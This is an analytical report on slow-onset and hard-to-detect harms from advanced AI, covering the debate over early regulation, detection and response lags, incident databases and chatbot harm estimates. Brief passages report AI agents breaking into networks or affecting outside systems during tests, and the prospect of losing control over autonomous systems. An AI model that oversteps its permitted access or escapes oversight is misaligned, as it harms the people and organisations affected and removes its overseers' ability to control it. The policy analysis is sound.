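# Slow-Onset Risks from Advanced AI, Present Harms and the Case for Acting Early

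## The argument for acting early and the objection from present harms

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the present frontier, including future systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. People who want governments to regulate it disagree about timing. Some want rules in force before anyone has shown that such systems cause a particular harm. Others would wait until the harm occurs, or would at least deal first with the harms AI already causes. The right timing depends largely on how quickly a harm becomes apparent, which can vary greatly.

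Someone can make a sexual deepfake by feeding photographs of a classmate into an image generator, then pass the fake nude round. The harm has a date, a victim and often a culprit, and the picture is evidence of it, so lawmakers know what to prohibit. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 17 bills on generative AI in the thirty days before 29 September 2024, some of them against sexually explicit deepfakes, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024).

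Suppose radiologists read scans with an AI system for ten years and slowly lose the ability to read them without it. Their daily work looks fine, perhaps better than before, and no patient can identify the day the harm occurred. The loss is discovered only when the system fails or someone tests the radiologists without it, and nobody has much reason to run that test. By then, the colleagues who learned to read scans unaided may have retired. This hypothetical example shows what such a harm would look like, but it is not evidence that the harm has happened.

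The first case is rather weak evidence about the second. It shows that some AI harms surface quickly and that the law can address them, but it cannot show that this is true of all AI harms, because a harm nobody has noticed cannot be cited as a counterexample. If nearly all known AI harms came to light quickly, that would partly reflect how AI causes harm and partly which harms get noticed. A lack of reported harm does not support the radiologists' side either, since it is consistent with both an unnoticed harm and no harm at all. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how hard people have looked.

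### The argument for early action

Early action means measures that governments or companies take before anyone has established a harm, from monitoring duties to limits on deployment. Reactive governance means making rules after people have observed harms. The argument for early action runs:

- **E1.** Some grave risks from advanced AI build up slowly or out of sight.
- **E2.** By the time anyone can prove the harm, it is hard to reverse.
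- **E3.** Effective rules take years to make and bring into force.
- **E4.** So some measures must come before proof.

Underneath is a comparison of times. Let *D* be the detection lag, the time from the start of a harm until someone notices it and traces it to its cause. Let *R* be the response lag, the time from detection until a measure that reduces the harm takes effect. Let *N* be the time from the start of the harm to the point of no return, after which nobody can stop or undo it at acceptable cost. Reactive governance succeeds only if

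*D* + *R* < *N*.

If E1 is true, *D* is long. If E2 is true, *N* is not much longer than *D* and may be shorter. If E3 is true, *R* is long.

Suppose the radiologists' skill begins to fade in year 0, hospitals notice in year 8, a new training scheme takes five years to set up, and the last people who could teach in it retire in year 10. The scheme arrives three years too late. If a rule had made hospitals test unaided reading every second year, they might have noticed in year 2 and had the scheme running by year 7. The testing rule is early action because it comes before proof of harm, but it bans nothing. It shortens *D* enough for hospitals to react in time.

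E4 is therefore a modest conclusion that does not justify any particular measure. It also depends on the premise, which its defenders often leave unstated, that some measure available now would reduce the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks, even though nobody yet knows the exact form of the harm. A duty to report incidents might meet that condition even if a ban on training new models would not.

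The best-known scientific statement of the case comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They hold that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon, and they observe that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, which for AI could be too long. They propose requirements that tighten automatically when AI systems reach set capabilities and relax if progress slows. But they worry mostly about sudden advances and an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems, and such a loss need not be slow. One passage fits E1 closely. They suggest that companies, governments and armies may hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than people, and may cut back on checking those decisions for fear that rivals will outcompete them. AI would then come to fill critical roles with no single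 event to mark the change. They offer little on E3, describing governance as lagging but giving no figures for how long rules take.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) address E1 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by arguing that, because researchers study what they can measure, a policy that waits for evidence will neglect whatever is hard to measure. Their example is bias in language models. Developers can easily spot openly hateful statements about a group and train them away, but subtler associations persist in the same models. They also argue that requiring very strong evidence before acting can be self-defeating, because it blocks the transparency rules that would have produced the evidence.

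### The timing objection and the priority objection

The timing objection is that AI's harms show themselves fast enough for reactive governance to suffice. Critics of early regulation tend to put it in a sentence or two, so the steps have to come from reconstruction:

- **T1.** AI's present harms surface within months.
- **T2.** The harms of future AI will resemble them.
- **T3.** Institutions can respond in time once a harm has surfaced.
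- **T4.** So early action is unnecessary.

The objection depends mostly on T2, which is vulnerable because it has to cover every grave harm that future AI might do, whereas E1 needs only some exceptions. A defender can weaken T2 to say that the exceptions will be so rare or so mild that early action is seldom worthwhile. That version is harder to refute, and it is probably what most critics mean.

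Several people who come close to this objection actually argue that we know too little to act. Casper and his co-authors collect examples of this argument. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability), and that policymakers should stay noncommittal. Either view may be right, but waiting is safe only if we will learn enough in time, and that does not follow from our knowing too little now.

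The priority objection is that governments and researchers should deal with present harms before uncertain future ones. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) make a careful case for this in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argue that if runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, then the harms already under way are more urgent, and work on those can start at once. They also doubt that a society that will not do the hard work of managing the AI it has can be trusted to manage future AI. They still endorse the precautionary principle and want concrete steps against risks that have not yet materialised, though they give present harms priority.

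Either objection can be true while the other is false. If every AI harm surfaced within weeks and governments corrected it within the year, the timing objection would hold. But present harms would not automatically deserve priority for money and attention, because they might be slight, and a little preparation might make a larger harm next year much easier to handle. If professional skill instead eroded unnoticed and permanently, the timing objection would fail. The priority objection might still hold, because victims of deepfakes have a claim to help today, and because lawmakers know how to ban deepfakes but may not know how to preserve radiologists' skills.

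The priority objection also counts against early action only to the extent that early action competes with work on present harms for money, attention or legislative time. Bengio and Hinton's group argues that the two do not compete, because present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and remedies.

### The public dispute, 2023 to 2025

The dispute reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the institute dates to 22 March and its critics date to 28 March. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. This is a demanding form of early action because it puts the burden of proof on developers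 before any harm has occurred.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. They accused the signatories of steering discussion towards imaginary digital minds and away from exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They raised the priority objection but not the timing objection, since they wanted immediate regulation, with mandatory disclosure of training data and model designs. Their list also fits poorly with T1, because some of the harms that critics call present are slow. A deepfake surfaces in days, but power concentrates over years, and no single incident marks it.

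On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published it, said in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that governments and industry must confront this risk while also dealing with immediate ones. Nature's editors argued in a June editorial that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race for AI, weakens the case for regulating the industry, and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023), two Cambridge scholars of catastrophic risk, replied in *Nature and the Machines* that people can attend to two things at once, and that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it.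 Their rule helps decide whether to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't establish how likely the disaster is.

In 2024 the argument moved from open letters to a bill, SB 1047, introduced by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping people create new pathogens or attack the power grid, and to take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She complained that the bill was "skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while it largely ignored demonstrable ones, including misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual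 deepfakes. She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, and pointed out that the standardised tests on which the bill relied did not yet exist. These last two points, about proof, are closer to the timing objection than her complaint about priorities, though she did not claim that proof would arrive in time.

Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the California legislature considers bills one at a time, and he listed nine others then before it on deepfakes, discrimination, election deception and similar matters. He also argued that if lawmakers waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never legislate.

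Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He did not simply favor waiting, though supporters of early action sometimes present him that way. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and asked for proactive guardrails. He also insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he faulted the bill for singling out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. His position leaves open the hard question of what evidence could count before a catastrophe. That year's legislative session also offers a little evidence that work on future harms need not displace work on present ones. Legislators working on SB 1047 still passed many bills on present harms, and by his own count Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the month before the veto.

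Governments elsewhere were also paying less attention to catastrophic risk. International summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024 had focused on safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that the French hosts of the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, replaced "safety" in the title with "action", meaning adoption. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'* reports that Vance, the US vice president, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, the final declaration contained no substantial safety commitments. The United States and Britain declined to sign it.

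Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the change in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), calling existential risk a distraction from "real and urgent risks". His examples of real risks included amateurs building chemical or biological weapons with AI's help, which is close to what Lofgren had classed as hypothetical six months before, so writers disagree about which harms are present and which are speculative. The shift away from existential risk also did not clearly benefit work on present harms. Speakers in Paris dismissed existential risk as science fiction, but discussion of current harms was muted too, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. One summit cannot settle whether the two kinds of concern compete.

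### Who holds what

Few people hold the timing objection in full. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, perhaps comes closest. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting developers release products without prior approval. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) supported waiting for a different reason. It argued that general intelligence seemed remote, so researchers had "plenty of time" and should work on present harms first. That argument concerns how far off the danger is and does not address how soon anyone would notice it. It also relied on the view that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which later systems have made outdated.

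The priority objection has many more defenders, and most of them want regulation now. Bengio and Hinton, Wiener, and Casper and his co-authors all favour early action, though for Casper's group that mainly means rules that require evidence to be disclosed. The premises on which these camps differ can be tested, as follows.

| Claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| Harms can build up slowly or unseen (E1); present harms surface within months (T1) | Acute, delayed, diffuse and undetected harms; What incident records miss and what studies of slow harms find |
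| Future harms will resemble present ones (T2) | Whether risks from advanced AI arrive slowly or suddenly; Past technologies whose slow harms followed visible ones |
| Proof comes too late to reverse the harm (E2) | Past technologies whose slow harms followed visible ones; Past cases where reaction worked, early action worked or the alarm was false |
| Rules take years (E3); institutions can respond in time (T3) | Past cases where reaction worked, early action worked or the alarm was false; How quickly governments and companies have reacted to AI harms |
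| Some measures must precede proof (E4); early action is unnecessary (T4) | When it pays to act before harm is proven |
| Work on future risks comes at the expense of present harms (a ground for the priority objection) | Whether concern for future risks takes attention from present harms |

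## Acute, delayed, diffuse and undetected harms

People may call a harm slow because it builds up gradually, begins long after its cause, spreads so thinly that no single case stands out, goes unnoticed for some other reason, or takes a long time to undo. An AI harm can have any one of these properties without the others. T1, the premise that AI's present harms surface within months, is about how soon people notice a harm, so examples of harms that merely start quickly do not support it.

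### Five properties

*Speed of onset* is how fast the damage builds once it has begun. *Latency* is the gap between exposure to the cause and the appearance of the harm. Suppose an AI coding agent leaves a flaw in a hospital's software, and three years later a thief finds it and copies every patient record in an hour. This harm has a sudden onset and a latency of three years. An inspector who checked the software six months after the agent wrote it might have reported no problems.

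*Diffuseness* is how thinly a harm spreads over people or institutions, *detectability* is how easily someone can notice it and trace it to its cause, and *reversibility* is how fully it can be undone. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) draws similar distinctions by listing long latency, invisibility and the repetition of minor harms across a population as "meta-harms", which affect how a harm unfolds rather than who or what suffers it.

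An acute harm follows its cause within hours to months as a distinct event, but it can still go undetected. An AI agent might break into a company's network in an afternoon, and the staff might not find out for weeks if it disrupts nothing they use every day. Such break-ins do happen. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had affected outside systems during tests.

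Biased hiring software does harm from its first day of use, but the harm is hard to detect and might never surface. When a system ranks disabled applicants too low, each rejected applicant sees only an ordinary rejection. *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations of the Human Rights Legal Framework* (Teo, 2022) quotes the disability rights activist Mia Ahlgren, who asks how such a person would know that an algorithm had rejected them, or that their disability had anything to do with it. An employer could find the bias by comparing thousands of decisions, but no single applicant could.

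Job loss can be the reverse, gradual yet visible. The World Internet Conference cites research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, while employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. Administrative records documented the fall, but the researchers could not separate AI's effect from other influences, such as changes in how firms hire. If AI did eliminate some of those jobs, researchers still cannot confirm it after four years of good statistics.

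Job counts are also relatively easy to track. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on robots and other AI-controlled machines, points out that employment statistics record whether people have jobs but generally not what they do in them. In Liu's example, robots take over moving goods around a warehouse while people continue to pick and pack. The occupation survives, and the change may first appear in wages or hours.

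Checking an AI system's outputs one by one can also miss harm. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which deals with emotional harms, observes that over-dependence on a chatbot can develop across many exchanges, none of which a reviewer could necessarily flag as wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that everyday use may gradually change what people believe and how much they rely on AI, and that these effects get less attention than catastrophes because catastrophes are easier to imagine. These are good reasons to expect such harm to be hard to see, but they don't show how much of it there is.

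A harm may be reversible or irreversible whether it is acute, delayed, diffuse or undetected. A bank can refund customers for an error it overlooked for years, but a hospital cannot make stolen records private again even if it discovers the theft within the hour.

| Case | Onset | Latency | Spread | Detection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an AI agent | Hours | None | One company | Possibly weeks | Systems yes, leaked data no |
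| Theft through an old software flaw | An hour | Three years | One hospital's patients | Quick if the thief sells the data | Low |
| Biased ranking of applicants | Immediate | None | Thousands of applicants | Only by comparing many decisions | Partial |
| Job loss | Years | Varies | An age group or occupation | Easy to notice, hard to trace | Partial and slow |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Months or years | Varies | Many users | Hard from single replies | Uncertain |

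The World Internet Conference recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, sustained monitoring for effects that accumulate, and testing before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. These recommendations are sensible, but monitoring an effect that accumulates requires knowing what to measure and, for diffuse harms, measuring it in a great many people.

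### Why diffuse harms are hard to detect

Suppose 10% of people have trouble sleeping, and a popular AI product raises that to 10.5% among its users. A researcher compares users with non-users. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. Here *p* is 0.1025 and *d* is 0.005, so *n* is 16 × 0.1025 × 0.8975 / 0.000025, or about 59,000 people per group. Because the formula squares *d*, an effect half as large would take about four times as many people, roughly 233,000 per group. If the product instead doubled the rate to 20%, about 200 would do.

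Now suppose the product gives one user in a thousand a condition that normally affects one person in a million. Among 5,000 users, we would expect 0.005 cases without the product and about five with it. If the product had no effect, the chance of seeing even two cases would be about one in 80,000. Doctors can become suspicious of such a pattern without a formal study, and they traced the damage done by thalidomide and DES partly because the conditions were so rare.

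With 100 million users, the sleep problem would nonetheless affect more people, an extra 500,000 compared with about 100,000 for the rare condition. People are much more likely to notice a harm that stands out from the background, so the harms they know about will tend to be the unusual ones, which are not necessarily the largest.

A larger sample reduces only random error. If users of the product are younger than non-users, or were more anxious to begin with, that alone could produce a half-point difference, even with a million participants. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers may also struggle to find non-users who are otherwise similar to users.

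Still, 59,000 is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of customers. The company could turn a feature on for a randomly chosen group of them and compare that group with the rest, which would deal with the differences in age and temperament. It would also need data on customers' sleep, or whatever else the feature might affect, and usage records may not contain that.

### Slow violence and creeping crises

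Scholars in other fields were studying harms like these long before the dispute about AI. The literary scholar Rob Nixon coined the term "slow violence" in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) for "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", such as poisoning by toxic waste or the effects of climate change. He argues that people usually think of violence as an event, so they fail to recognise damage that spreads over decades as violence. One of his examples is the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear bombs by 1958. The explosions were conspicuous, but women on the islands were still giving birth to fatally deformed babies well into the 1980s.

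Nixon's explanation of why such harms continue applies to both the detection lag and the response lag. Detection takes longer because casualties go uncounted and people forget the cause before the effects appear. The response takes longer because politicians who face voters every two or four years gain little by preventing damage that would appear decades later, and their usual answer, as he puts it, is "yes, but not now, not yet".

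Sue Anne Teo, a human rights scholar at Lund University, applies the idea to AI in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights* (2025). She argues that AI wears down human rights at three levels. People become less able to understand the harms that AI systems do to them or to hold anyone to account. The justifications for particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, begin to weaken. Even the idea of human dignity, on which the whole framework rests, is not enough to address some of the challenges that AI poses.

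The second and third levels concern the ideas behind the law, and it is hard to say what observation would show that the justification for a right had eroded. Teo's argument therefore gives a reason to worry about E1 without showing how far any erosion has gone. Her 2022 paper is easier to connect with practice. There she argues that AI's harms fit human rights law badly in how noticeable they are, when they occur and what causes them. She cites a rule in the European Convention on Human Rights under which the court can, with exceptions, reject applications from people who have suffered no "significant disadvantage". A harm that affects a million people very slightly could fail that test in every individual case.

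A harm can also develop in plain sight. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time, is foreshadowed by smaller events, receives varying attention and is inadequately addressed by the authorities. They draw on an older classification of crises by how quickly they start and end. In it, a creeping crisis starts and ends slowly, while a "long-shadow" crisis starts suddenly and ends slowly.

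In their account, the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, although many Americans were already dying of it before then. They also describe how officials can prolong a creeping crisis by dealing well with its symptoms. One of their examples is the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments. Each leak looks like a manageable incident, and once officials have dealt with it, attention may fade while the build-up continues. This is a problem for T3, the premise that institutions can respond in time once a harm has surfaced.

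The definition counts a slow threat as a creeping crisis only if the response is inadequate, so it excludes threats that the authorities handle well. A list of creeping crises therefore cannot show how often institutions fail to deal with slow threats. Boin and his co-authors also see an advantage in slowness, because it gives the authorities time to act if they realise that they need to.

### The timing condition

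Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, used a model of a fishery to study how late managers could act and still avert a regime shift, a large and lasting change in an ecosystem. This is an ecological counterpart of the condition *D* + *R* < *N*, under which detection and response must finish before the point of no return. Managers who could change the cause quickly, for instance by cutting fishing, could wait until the shift had begun. Those who could change it only gradually, for instance by restoring habitat along the shore, had to start well before (summarised in Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Turning back from the brink*, 2010). The warning signs grew strong only once the shift was under way, which was usually too late for gradual remedies.

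Nobody has comparable equations for a society's dependence on AI, so none of the model's numbers apply to it. But whether a warning comes early enough still depends on how long the remedy takes. A company can switch off a harmful feature in a day, while a profession that has stopped training people may need a decade to start again, so the same warning might be early enough for the company and too late for the profession.

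*R* is rarely short when a remedy needs a new law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month. An official reaction does not always end the lag. Liu counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. The condition here is stricter, because *R* ends only when a measure reduces the harm.

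Here is an invented case that passes. An insurer's new AI system begins rejecting 1,000 valid dental claims a month. Patients complain immediately, and the regulator traces the rejections to the system within two months. The insurer takes four more months to fix it. The insurer keeps its records for six years, so it can find and repay everyone during that time. *D* + *R* is six months and *N* is six years.

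Even so, 6,000 people go without their money for a while, and some of them may put off treatment and lose a tooth. Reversible harm accumulates throughout both lags, so at a steady rate of *h* cases a month, the total is *h* × (*D* + *R*). When the use of a system is growing fast enough, the most harm occurs in the final weeks of delay. If the insurer were extending the system to new customers so that wrongful rejections doubled every month, the total after six months would be 63,000, with 32,000 of them in the last month.

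The second invented case fails because *D* + *R* is longer than *N*. A company sells a talking AI toy for one-year-olds, and 100,000 children a year receive one. The toy raises the share of these children with a speech delay from 10% to 10.5%, or one extra case per 200 children. A child recovers only if the parents take the toy away before the sixth birthday, so *N* is five years. Schools first test speech at the age of seven, six years after the first children got the toy, and researchers need two more years to trace the extra cases to it, so *D* is eight years. Parliament then takes two years to ban the toy, so *D* + *R* is ten years.

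By the time of the ban, everyone who received the toy in its first five years on sale has turned six. At 500 extra cases a year, 2,500 of them have a permanent delay. Another 2,500 children, who received the toy later, can still recover, because each child has a separate point of no return.

### Three ways of acting early

Early action can speed up detection or the response, or postpone exposure. For the toy, health visitors could test every child's speech at three instead of leaving it to the schools. That would cut *D* from eight years to four, assuming researchers still needed two years to find the cause. Parliament could also give a regulator advance authority to suspend sales of a harmful toy, which might cut *R* from two years to six months.

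| Early action | *D* (years) | *R* (years) | *D* + *R* (years) | Children with a permanent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Power to suspend sales | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1,750 |
| Speech tests at three | 4 | 2 | 6 | 500 |
| Both | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The tests cost money and the power to suspend sales could be misused, but neither measure limits sales of the toy before anyone has found a harm. Liu's proposals for robots include both kinds of measure. Companies would report where they deploy robots and which tasks the robots take over. Help for affected workers would start automatically when preset conditions were met, without a new political decision. Liu warns that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see and still lag badly if most companies do not report.

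Researchers can detect harms sooner without any new law. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues at Google (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and flagged about 575,000 as concerning AI harms. They found growing complaints, including about privacy and security breaches by AI agents and about the grief people feel when a company discontinues an AI companion. They claim that this method detects harms sooner. However, about three in ten of the flagged posts that they checked by hand were not about AI harms, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The method also depends on people noticing a harm. Parents might well post about a toy that frightened their child, but they would be unlikely to mention a speech delay that they had no reason to connect with the toy.

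Postponing exposure is the only one of the three that restricts the technology itself. A regulator might allow the company to sell the toy to just 1,000 families until their children had taken a speech test. This would limit the harm to about five extra cases but make it almost impossible to detect, because the regulator would expect 105 delayed children instead of 100, a difference well within the range of chance. By the earlier formula, a trial with a good chance of detecting the effect would need about 59,000 children with the toy and as many without it. Roughly 295 of the children with the toy would develop a delay because of it. If health visitors tested them at three, their parents would still have three years to take it away.

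## What incident records miss and what studies of slow harms find

Testing the claim that AI's present harms surface within months (T1) requires a list of those harms. The two best-known public lists are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Both lists have grown since. Rowe and colleagues give more than 1,600 entries for the AI Incident Database and more than 17,000 for the OECD monitor, though the OECD total probably includes hazards.

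Both lists draw mainly on news reports, so they are a fair sample of AI's harms only if harms that make the news resemble those that do not.

### How a harm gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in an incident database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of an AI system, and make a record of it that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

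Their example of a harm that is unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people who live in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No borrower can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. A chatbot that tells an American user something shocking is much more likely to be recorded, because the user can post the reply, the post can spread, and the company may have to make a statement. A self-driving car that kills someone is also much more likely to be recorded, because a regulator will investigate. Other cases, such as biased algorithms that come to light through lawsuits, fall in between.

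A harm has to pass all six filters to reach the database, so small differences at each one produce a large difference overall. If a fatal crash had a 90% chance of passing each filter, independently of the others, 53% of such crashes would be recorded. If the biased credit model had a 50% chance at each filter, fewer than 2% of such cases would be. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The ranking of harms by how likely they are to be recorded is a judgement based on how the databases work.

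A harm may also be missing from the database for reasons other than slowness. A sudden harm to poor people in a remote region may never reach the English-language press. Some harms become too common to record incident by incident. Mengesha and his co-authors think sexual deepfakes have reached that point, and that surveys would now measure them better than lists of incidents. A gap in the database is therefore not automatically evidence for E1, the premise that some grave risks build up slowly or out of sight.

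The way each database gathers reports distorts the record further. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they come across about incidents. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It processes them in four-day windows, so it may count a death linked to a chatbot in March and the lawsuit that follows in June as two incidents. The databases can therefore list the most dramatic harms several times, and they omit others entirely.

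How a database defines an incident also affects which harms it records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare several databases' definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event", which, read literally, excludes anything gradual. The OECD's definition is broader because it allows for a series of events. But nobody has settled whether the harm counts as one incident, thousands, or none when one model affects a great many people slightly.

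Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges this limit in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. She studied more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using a framework that requires a direct link between an AI system's behavior and the harm. She notes that some possible harms rarely take the form of incidents, such as the effects of over-reliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships, and she excludes them from her study.

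Companies have better data than journalists, but their monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and her co-authors cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were technical failures, which engineers had set out to catch. The review adds that companies may be unable to detect some diffuse harms and would then depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

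Even recorded incidents are a poor test of T1, because many entries do not say when the harm began, and without that date nobody can calculate how long the harm took to surface. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three databases and examined 1,901 incidents closely. They found a start date for 1,036 and had to use the date under which the database listed the incident for the other 865.

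### Counts and rates

The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. If the count doubles in a year, any one of these may have doubled while the other two stayed the same. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a rising count that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, or from a low count that they are safe.

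Mengesha and his co-authors try to separate the three for one harm. They ask how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when Americans seek support for either. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

To estimate the true numbers, they start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They apply that share to all American chatbot users, whom they estimate at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then use OpenAI's published comparisons of how often its successive models respond badly in such conversations to infer a bad-response rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% in the last three months of the year.

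| US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The database suggests a very sharp rise in harm, while the estimated harm rose by about two-thirds and chatbots became considerably safer per conversation. These findings are compatible. More people received a harmful response in 2025 because use grew faster than safety improved.

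The estimates are rough. They treat every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, although teenagers favour companion apps that may behave worse. OpenAI's percentages also came from conversations it had selected as challenging, so applying them to all such conversations probably makes the totals too high. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm and 1.5 in the exposure, the study's model gave a 59% chance that the rate had fallen while exposure rose and a 10% chance that both had risen. The remaining 32% of cases were inconclusive. Even large corrections would not close the gap between a dozen entries and millions of conversations. The entries are mostly suicides, safety tests and general warnings, and ordinary bad replies leave no public record.

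### Children and company filings

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 public reports of AI harming or endangering people under 18. They took 1,143 of these from the OECD monitor and the rest from the other two databases. Two researchers classified each case by the kind of harm and by what had gone wrong. A third of the incidents, 447, involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. Addiction or compulsive use was the main harm in only 79.

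The study warns against concluding that sexualisation is the larger problem. According to the study, its method probably undercounts dependence, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional difficulties, because they build up in private and rarely produce an event to report. The size of the undercount is unknown because the study has no independent measure of these harms.

One of their cases shows how a slow harm can be recorded as a different kind of harm. A fourteen-year-old American boy talked to a character on the companion app Character.AI for several months, became attached to it, and died by suicide in 2024. The researchers classify the harm as loss of life because the press reported that outcome. His dependence appears only in the column for what went wrong. If another child became just as dependent and lost friends and sleep, but nothing happened that a newspaper would cover, the data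 would not include that child, whether or not the child recovered.

Company disclosures do not reliably fill the gap. Firms listed in the United States must tell investors in their filings about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings from before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk either time.

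Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes an error, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. In one of the paper's examples, changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors about harmful chatbot output but not about this kind of harm.

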